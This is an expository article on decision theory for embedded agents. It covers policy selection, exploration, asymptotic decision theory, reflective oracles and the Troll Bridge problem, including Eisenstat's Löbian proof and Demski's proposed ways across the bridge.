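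This procedure handles Agent Simulates Predictor if f(n) is early enough compared with the stage the predictor can reach. The predictor can then reproduce the choice of policy, including any random choice, and it fills the large box when the policy is to one-box. The early market learns that one-boxing policies lead to full boxes, which LIEDT's trials of single actions could not show. In XOR Blackmail, the early market's comparison of whole policies shows that the chance of disaster is the same under either, so the agent refuses. For the prisoner's dilemma, Demski considered NicerBot a plausible outcome but did not prove it.

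The function f is hard to choose. If it grows too fast, the early market's prices already reflect the prediction, and the agent two-boxes again. If it grows too slowly, important decisions depend on a market with poor beliefs. Demski gave no principled way to choose f and called the method "just a dirty trick". In a later comment on the post, Richard Ngo asked whether a still earlier stage could decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra stages protect the agent from learning too much too soon, but also give more power to a stage with very little information. Soto thinks nobody can remove this trade-off in general, because that would require knowing beforehand which information an agent is better off ignoring.

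Agents that reason by proof probably cannot use the trick. A logical inductor can learn to trust a predictor whose logic is stronger than its own, but a proof-based agent would have to decide early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent will do, yet late enough to check that the predictor's proofs are sound. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* thought it very unlikely that such a moment exists, because of the bounded form of Löb's theorem.

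If exploration is left to an early stage, the agent may know at a later stage that no trial is taking place, and then the actions it will not take have probability zero again. In 2018 a researcher designed a test environment around this problem. The agent receives an accurate description of how it tends to behave and an observation from which it can infer whether it is exploring. It must forecast the utility of every action. The environment usually carries out the action with the highest forecast but sometimes a random one, and it scores the agent on both the utility it gets and its forecast for the action carried out.

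An agent can do fairly well here by ignoring the observation, because every action then keeps some probability. But this agent wastes any other useful information in the observation. An agent that updates on the observation in the ordinary way learns whether it is exploring and can no longer condition on some of its actions. A follow-up version defined an optimal agent for a family of such problems in which the agent does not know how to decode the observation.

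### Doing without random trials

A commenter on the test environment called exploration a hack and argued that an agent should need only the uncertainty it naturally has before it finishes thinking. Another pointed out that nearly all algorithms for repeated gambles, such as choosing between slot machines, rely on trying options that look worse. The first commenter replied that a trial in a repeated gamble yields information for later rounds, whereas in a single decision it only makes the conditional expectations well defined.

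Asymptotic decision theory tries to replace exploration with optimism. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018), the agent starts with a finite list of models, each a function from a whole strategy to the utility that strategy would earn. The agent discards any model that, given the agent's own algorithm, does not return the utility the agent actually gets. It then picks the remaining model that predicts the highest achievable utility and follows the best strategy in that model. If the agent earns less than the model predicted, the model becomes less likely to pass the check next time. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the correct model applies "always one-box" to both the agent's choice and the predictor's forecast, so it predicts that this strategy earns the million, and the agent learns to one-box.

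The post also lists serious faults in the theory. Optimism fails when the list of models is infinite. Suppose that pressing a button always gives a shock, and for every number n there is a model in which the shocks stop after n presses. However many shocks the agent has had, there is still a model in which the next press gives none, so the agent keeps pressing. The theory also scores each choice separately, so an agent that follows it cannot plan a sequence of choices.

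An earlier paper on the theory contained a proof that its central method does at least as well as every strategy it considers, but that result is false. In a simple counterexample, two players always use the same strategy and must make the same move to succeed. "Always left" and "always right" both succeed every time. Because they score equally, the original method mixed them half and half, so the players matched only half the time. The improved account contains a weaker conjecture, which its author could neither prove nor refute and suspected was false.

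Another approach keeps ordinary conditioning but gives the agent a consistent way to predict itself. A program cannot in general do this, because it could compute the prediction and do the opposite. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) developed an imaginary device that answers questions about the likely output of programs, including programs that consult it. The device avoids contradiction by answering some borderline questions at random. A program that asks which of two outputs it is more likely to give, and then gives the other, gives each half the time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles to construct beliefs under which each player gives some probability to what the others will actually do. These beliefs are limit-computable, meaning a program can approach them through successive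 guesses, though there may be no way to tell how close a guess is.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) studies agents that use one set of beliefs to predict both their own actions and what they will observe. Such an agent treats its own action as evidence about the world, including other agents that resemble it. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can reason that if it cooperates, its copy probably does too. Unlike LIEDT, it does not have to learn this from surprising trials, because its hypotheses can include worlds in which the same program controls both players.

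These agents need what Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty, meaning that no possible history has probability zero, to keep their conditional expectations defined. One hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough. As in the cosmic-ray examples, though, the expectations may still not be sensible. If only the random hypothesis allows for some action, an agent that conditions on that action will expect random rewards, whatever the action would really bring. The paper's convergence theorem covers the agent's predictions along the history that actually occurs, so it does not guarantee correct beliefs about actions the agent never takes. The general result about games is limited in the same way. Each agent comes close to doing what is best by its own beliefs, but reaching an equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities requires further conditions.

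*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) examines a related agent that conditions on its next action and predicts its later ones. With a reflective oracle, the agent gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so it never divides by zero. Wyeth leaves open what happens when learning drives an action's probability very close to zero. Predicting its own later actions can also keep the agent from taking a good action. For example, an excellent swimmer that wants to reach another island might fear that it would choose to sink after jumping in. It would then stay ashore and never discover that it would have swum.

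Wyeth obtains accurate values for every action in one setting by assuming that faulty hardware always has some fixed chance of selecting any action. In a footnote, Wyeth admits that this amounts to "smuggling in a free exploration rate". Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent that is nearly certain it will keep choosing well comes close to the best possible result, but later marked the theorem as broken. The proof fails because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

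## Troll Bridge: how the repair itself can be turned against the agent

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying where it is. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", and the agent then gets −10. The only good reason to cross is that crossing looks like the better choice. Crossing because of faulty logic, the chicken rule or a random exploration step counts as dumb. The chicken rule and exploration are meant to keep the agent's view of crossing accurate, but here they make the agent certain that crossing would get the bridge blown up, although it could have crossed safely.

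Sam Eisenstat devised the problem. Demski, whose post *Troll Bridge* gives the fullest account, thinks that Benson-Tilsen probably added the story about the troll.

### A counterexample about the lengths of proofs

Eisenstat was responding to an informal conjecture by Garrabrant, which researchers nicknamed the "trolljecture". Suppose PA has a short proof of "if the agent does A, then B happens", while any proof of "if the agent does A, then B does not happen" is much longer or does not exist. Garrabrant conjectured that B is then a real consequence of A. This looked promising for agents that follow the chicken rule, because the genuine proof about the $10 bill is short and the rule keeps the agent from finding spurious proofs.

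In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat refuted this with two short programs. The original payoffs were 10, 5 and 0. With those of Troll Bridge, the programs are:

```
U():
    if A() = stay:          return 0
    if PA is inconsistent:  return −10
    otherwise:              return 10

A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10":  return cross
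    otherwise:                              return stay
```

The agent crosses if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 10". It needs no other test, because staying is worth 0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including this statement, and the agent would cross because of unsound logic, which is when the troll acts. The test also works as a chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent does not cross, the statement would follow vacuously, and the agent would cross.

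Let C be the sentence "if A() = cross, then U() = −10".

1. Suppose PA proves C.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. According to its code, PA must have proved "if A() = cross then U() = 10".
3. PA has now proved that crossing yields −10 and that it yields 10. It follows that PA proves the agent does not cross.
4. PA can also check the proof mentioned in step 2 and see from the code that such a proof makes the agent cross. So PA proves that the agent does cross.
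5. PA has proved a contradiction, so it is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so it proves □C → C.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

PA is in fact consistent, so it does not also prove that crossing is worth 10, and the agent stays.

Demski's version of the proof applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general, but the order of steps above avoids the problem. *Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022) retold the argument, and a reader thought the argument assumed that whatever PA proves is true. Its author denied this. The argument needs "if PA proves C, then C" only for this one sentence, where it follows from the two programs.

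It makes sense that this agent stays. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proof can never establish that the bridge is safe. But the agent also proves that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as if stepping onto a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent, when one would expect it to be unsure what would happen.

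PA proves C and has no proof of the opposite, so under Garrabrant's conjecture, the explosion is a real consequence of crossing. Limiting the length of the agent's proof search doesn't help. PA can then prove, by running the agent's code, that the agent stays, and "if A() = cross then U() = 10" follows vacuously. But that proof must be longer than the agent's limit, because otherwise the agent would find it and cross. The proof of C remains short.

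Eisenstat traced the mistake to step 2, which reasons from the agent's crossing back to the proof that caused it. This inference is valid, but it is the wrong way to work out what an action would cause. In causal models, one imagines an action by cutting its links to its causes and following only its effects, but Eisenstat noted that logic has no good equivalent. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the conjecture based on a measure of distance between statements, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

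### An agent that could afford the risk

A proof-based agent cannot weigh risks, so its refusal to cross is understandable. Demski's second version uses an agent that can weigh them. It gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and probability 0 to whatever PA refutes, and it follows the chicken rule for probabilities:

- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(stay) = 0, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if the two are equal.

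The troll blows up the bridge only if the first line makes the agent cross. Suppose PA proves C. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so only the first line could make it cross, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. A proof of C would therefore make C true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves C. The agent is certain that crossing would give it −10, so it stays.

An agent that weighed the risk would cross. If it thought there was a 1% chance that its logic was faulty and the bridge would blow up, it would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But C doesn't allow such an estimate. The size of the loss makes no difference either, because the proof requires only that an explosion be worse than staying. If an explosion were worth −0.000001, the agent would value crossing at −0.000001, which is less than 0, so it would stay and forgo the 10, however confident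 it had been in its logic.

These results depend on what the agent does by default. If it crossed whenever the options tied, the second proof would not work as written. Demski responds by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default.

Another commenter, Andrew Jacob Sauer, objected that the argument seems to need an agent that knows everything PA proves. A limited agent might not have found the proof of C, and might cross because crossing looked good. If "proves" means "finds in the agent's own search", the agent can prove only finitely many things, and the usual form of Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski replied that a bounded form of the theorem covers such agents. The bounded form needs extra assumptions, though, and a limited search is not guaranteed to find the right proof.

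### Whether experience helps

Random exploration doesn't help the agent discover that the bridge is safe if the troll also punishes exploration. Crossing at random is another dumb reason to cross, so Demski has the troll blow up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10 in a certain round, and the agent crosses in that round. It did not choose to cross on the merits, so either it was exploring or PA is inconsistent. The bridge blows up in both cases, and Löb's theorem again gives a proof that crossing yields −10.

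Demski claims that LIEDT fails in the same way. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on almost every round and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the proof and stops. *Troll Bridge* omits the derivation, but Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* sketches one for a related agent, which uses the market of an early day f(n) to choose its policy for day n. If that market has a proof that crossing is bad, the agent will not choose a policy that crosses. It can then cross only while exploring, in which case the bridge blows up. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof that crossing is bad, at least when n is large. Using an earlier market only delays the failure, because the proof eventually becomes available to the market as long as f(n) keeps growing.

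Demski had not checked this sketch in detail, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano did not believe it. Christiano asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial money traded to make the agent cross. Such a trader might keep the estimated value of crossing high even after a proof that crossing was bad. The agent would then cross because crossing looked best, and the bridge would hold, so a proof of C would no longer make C true. Demski replied that the trader would lose its money at once in a market where prices jump to 1 as soon as a proof appears. If prices move to 1 quickly but not immediately, the delay might block the argument. Demski thought this unlikely but agreed that it needed checking. LIEDT plausibly stops crossing, but the published argument does not establish this.

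An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs, can also fail to cross. If it starts out thinking that crossing is bad, it crosses only while exploring, and the bridge blows up every time. But a learner that starts out thinking that crossing is good does fine. With epsilon at 0.02, it crosses by choice in 98% of rounds and by exploration in another 1%. Its average payoff per crossing is

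(0.98 × 10 − 0.01 × 10) / 0.99 ≈ 9.8

so it keeps crossing. LICDT would do worse, because it judges crossing only by its exploration days, when crossing always yields −10. It would refuse without needing any proof.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski gives two tests for a true Troll Bridge. The agent must fail no matter what it believed at the start, and there must still be a sense in which it could simply have crossed. The reinforcement learner's case fails the first test. A stricter troll could also blow up the bridge whenever the agent lacks a record of successful crossings, but then no agent could build such a record. That version fails the second test, because refusing to cross is the right choice.

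### Whether the agent is wrong to refuse

Some readers of Demski's post found the agent's reasoning sound. One summarised it roughly as follows: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that my logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic could prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and I should stay. Another reader argued that the agent is right about what kind of agent it is, since a program with its code crosses only if PA is inconsistent. An agent that cannot be sure its logic is consistent has no grounds to dismiss that possibility.

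A third reader thought a bystander should make this inference but the agent should not. A bystander who knows the code and sees the agent start to cross should expect an explosion, because faulty logic must have made it cross. When deciding, the agent should consider only what crossing would cause, and crossing does not cause its logic to be faulty. Demski agreed.

Demski objects that the reasoning is circular, as a chess example shows. A player sees that putting the queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player then reasons that only weak players put their queens in danger, that a weak player would bungle the checkmate, and therefore that the move is bad. The mistake is to treat the move as evidence of weakness before working out whether it is good. The agent at the bridge likewise rejects crossing only because it would have to be malfunctioning to cross, which follows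 from its rejecting crossing in the first place.

The critic answered that a player with only weak evidence for the checkmate may reasonably rely on a rule of thumb against risking the queen. Demski accepted that, and conceded that the proof-based agent's reasoning might be sane, since that agent would have to be malfunctioning to cross. But this defence does not work for the agent that uses probabilities. It could have crossed as a calculated risk, and only the circular argument makes crossing a sign of bad logic. This seems right, and it makes the probabilistic version much stronger evidence of a fault than the proof-based one.

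Demski compares the fault to the Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. A lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking is harmless. An agent that treats its own smoking as evidence of the lesion may refuse to smoke, even though refusing doesn't protect it from cancer. Both kinds of agent in Troll Bridge judge an action by adding it to what they know, as evidential decision theory does, so they treat crossing as evidence of faulty logic.

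*Musings on Exploration* argues instead that the problem is unfair. Randomised trials are a basic way to learn what causes what, and this troll targets them. Nobody should expect an agent to do well when the environment punishes its means of learning. A similar troll could defeat most methods of deciding when to try something new. For example, some methods add a bonus to an action's value for what the agent might learn from it, and a troll could blow up the bridge whenever that bonus was large. A troll could also punish a human for thinking "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens".

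The post suggested one exception, Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and then takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. A commenter objected that this is still random and so still vulnerable. The author replied that the troll needs to distinguish crossing by choice from crossing by exploration, and Thompson sampling has only one rule for choosing. But the author then conceded that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crossed when crossing was not its highest-ranked action.

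The charge of unfairness is convincing for trolls that punish exploration, but less so for the earlier versions, where the agent needs no trials and a proof defeats it. Several variants in *Musings* also work only if the agent starts out undervaluing the crossing, so they fail Demski's first test.

Demski has proposed a definition of fairness for agents that use logical inductors. Take two agents whose probabilities of taking each action approach the same limits. In a fair problem, their expected payoffs for each action also approach the same limits. It must also make no difference in the long run whether an agent took an action while exploring. If Sₙ is the sentence that triggers exploration on day n, then for every action a,

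E(Uₙ | Aₙ = a and Sₙ) and E(Uₙ | Aₙ = a)

must approach the same value. Troll Bridge for an exploring agent breaks this condition, because a crossing is worth −10 on exploration days and 10 on others. Demski did not think the definition especially good and hoped to handle some unfair problems too. Excluding them would not make exploration safe in any case. Newcomb's problem with a predictor that shares the agent's inductor meets the definition, and LIEDT still learns to two-box there.

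### Ways across the bridge

Dropping the chicken rule would remove one target for the troll, but it would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common. A commenter on *Musings* thought an agent might keep the rule in general but decide not to use it when facing a troll, though nobody in that exchange worked out how.

Another option is to weaken the link between proof and belief. If a logical inductor's market limited the size of bets, the price of a proved sentence might rise too slowly to stop the agent from crossing, and the Löbian argument would fail. Demski objects that this is an unprincipled exception. A set of beliefs that leaves free money for traders is normally faulty, and correcting that fault would again stop the agent from crossing.

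The commenter Chantiel suggested that the agent could stop following a line of thought once it saw the danger, or return to its earlier beliefs afterwards. Demski replied that the troll proof is short, so the agent would have to stop thinking very early, before its beliefs were any good. If it wrongly judged a useful line of thought to be dangerous, it might never find out.

Löb's theorem fails for "probability at least 0.95", as Eisenstat observed, so probabilities might seem to offer a way out. The theorem's proof relies on the fact that if PA proves A and "if A then B", it also proves B. But if A and "if A then B" each have probability 0.95, B may have a probability of only 0.90. Following Stuart Armstrong, Demski and colleagues similarly note in their 2025 work on self-trust that the obstacle Löb's theorem creates for agents that must prove their actions safe does not apply to agents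 that reason with probabilities.

Reasoning with probabilities does not by itself get an agent across the bridge. Demski's second agent reasons this way, but it treats whatever PA proves as certain, and the argument applies Löb's theorem to what PA proves. Only an agent that gives proofs less weight would escape the argument, and Demski's objection to loosening applies to that agent too.

Demski's 2021 proposal keeps the link between proof and belief but separates action counterfactuals from conditional expectations. Demski had argued that if an agent's two estimates differ, someone can offer it a set of bets that it will accept but is sure to lose money on. The estimates should therefore agree in practice, but the agent should not calculate one from the other, so they could differ in a situation that the agent only imagines.

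Suppose the agent's conditional and counterfactual estimates for crossing both start at 10, and it chooses by the counterfactual. If PA proved that crossing yields −10, the conditional estimate would fall to −10, but the counterfactual could stay at 10. The agent would then cross for a good reason, and the bridge would hold. A proof of C would therefore no longer make C true, so Löb's theorem would not apply, the proof need never appear, and both estimates could stay at 10. A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two estimates differed, but Demski argues that this would punish every agent that did not follow evidential decision theory. Agents that do follow it never cross, so no agent could win.

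Chantiel objected that such an agent is prepared to ignore conclusive evidence, and might do so elsewhere. Demski accepted this as a drawback of any solution, since the troll will trick any agent whose expectations always follow its proofs. The agent could still learn from experience that bridges like this one are safe. Another commenter replied that an agent needs a way to form its counterfactuals and correct them when they are wrong, rather than a fixed belief that crossing is worth 10.

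Mistaken estimates for actions the agent doesn't take are difficult to correct. The simplest version of the proposal requires only that the estimate for an action match what happens if the agent takes it. The agent has no chicken rule or forced exploration, and tries things only when it expects to learn something worth what it gives up. In Newcomb's problem with $10 and $1 in the boxes, this agent might one-box, receive $10, and still believe that two-boxing would have brought $11, since it never sees the result of two-boxing. A trader who bet on the true figure, $1, would apparently lose money, because the market would settle the bet according to the agent's mistaken belief.

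Demski therefore considered conditional bets that return the stake if the agent does not take the action, but with prices that cannot be forced by a proof. A trader who used the proof of C to bet that crossing ends in an explosion would make money only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. The prices of such bets would violate the usual formula for conditional probability, even for actions with a probability above zero. Demski thought this design would probably still need the chicken rule, and had not yet built a working version.
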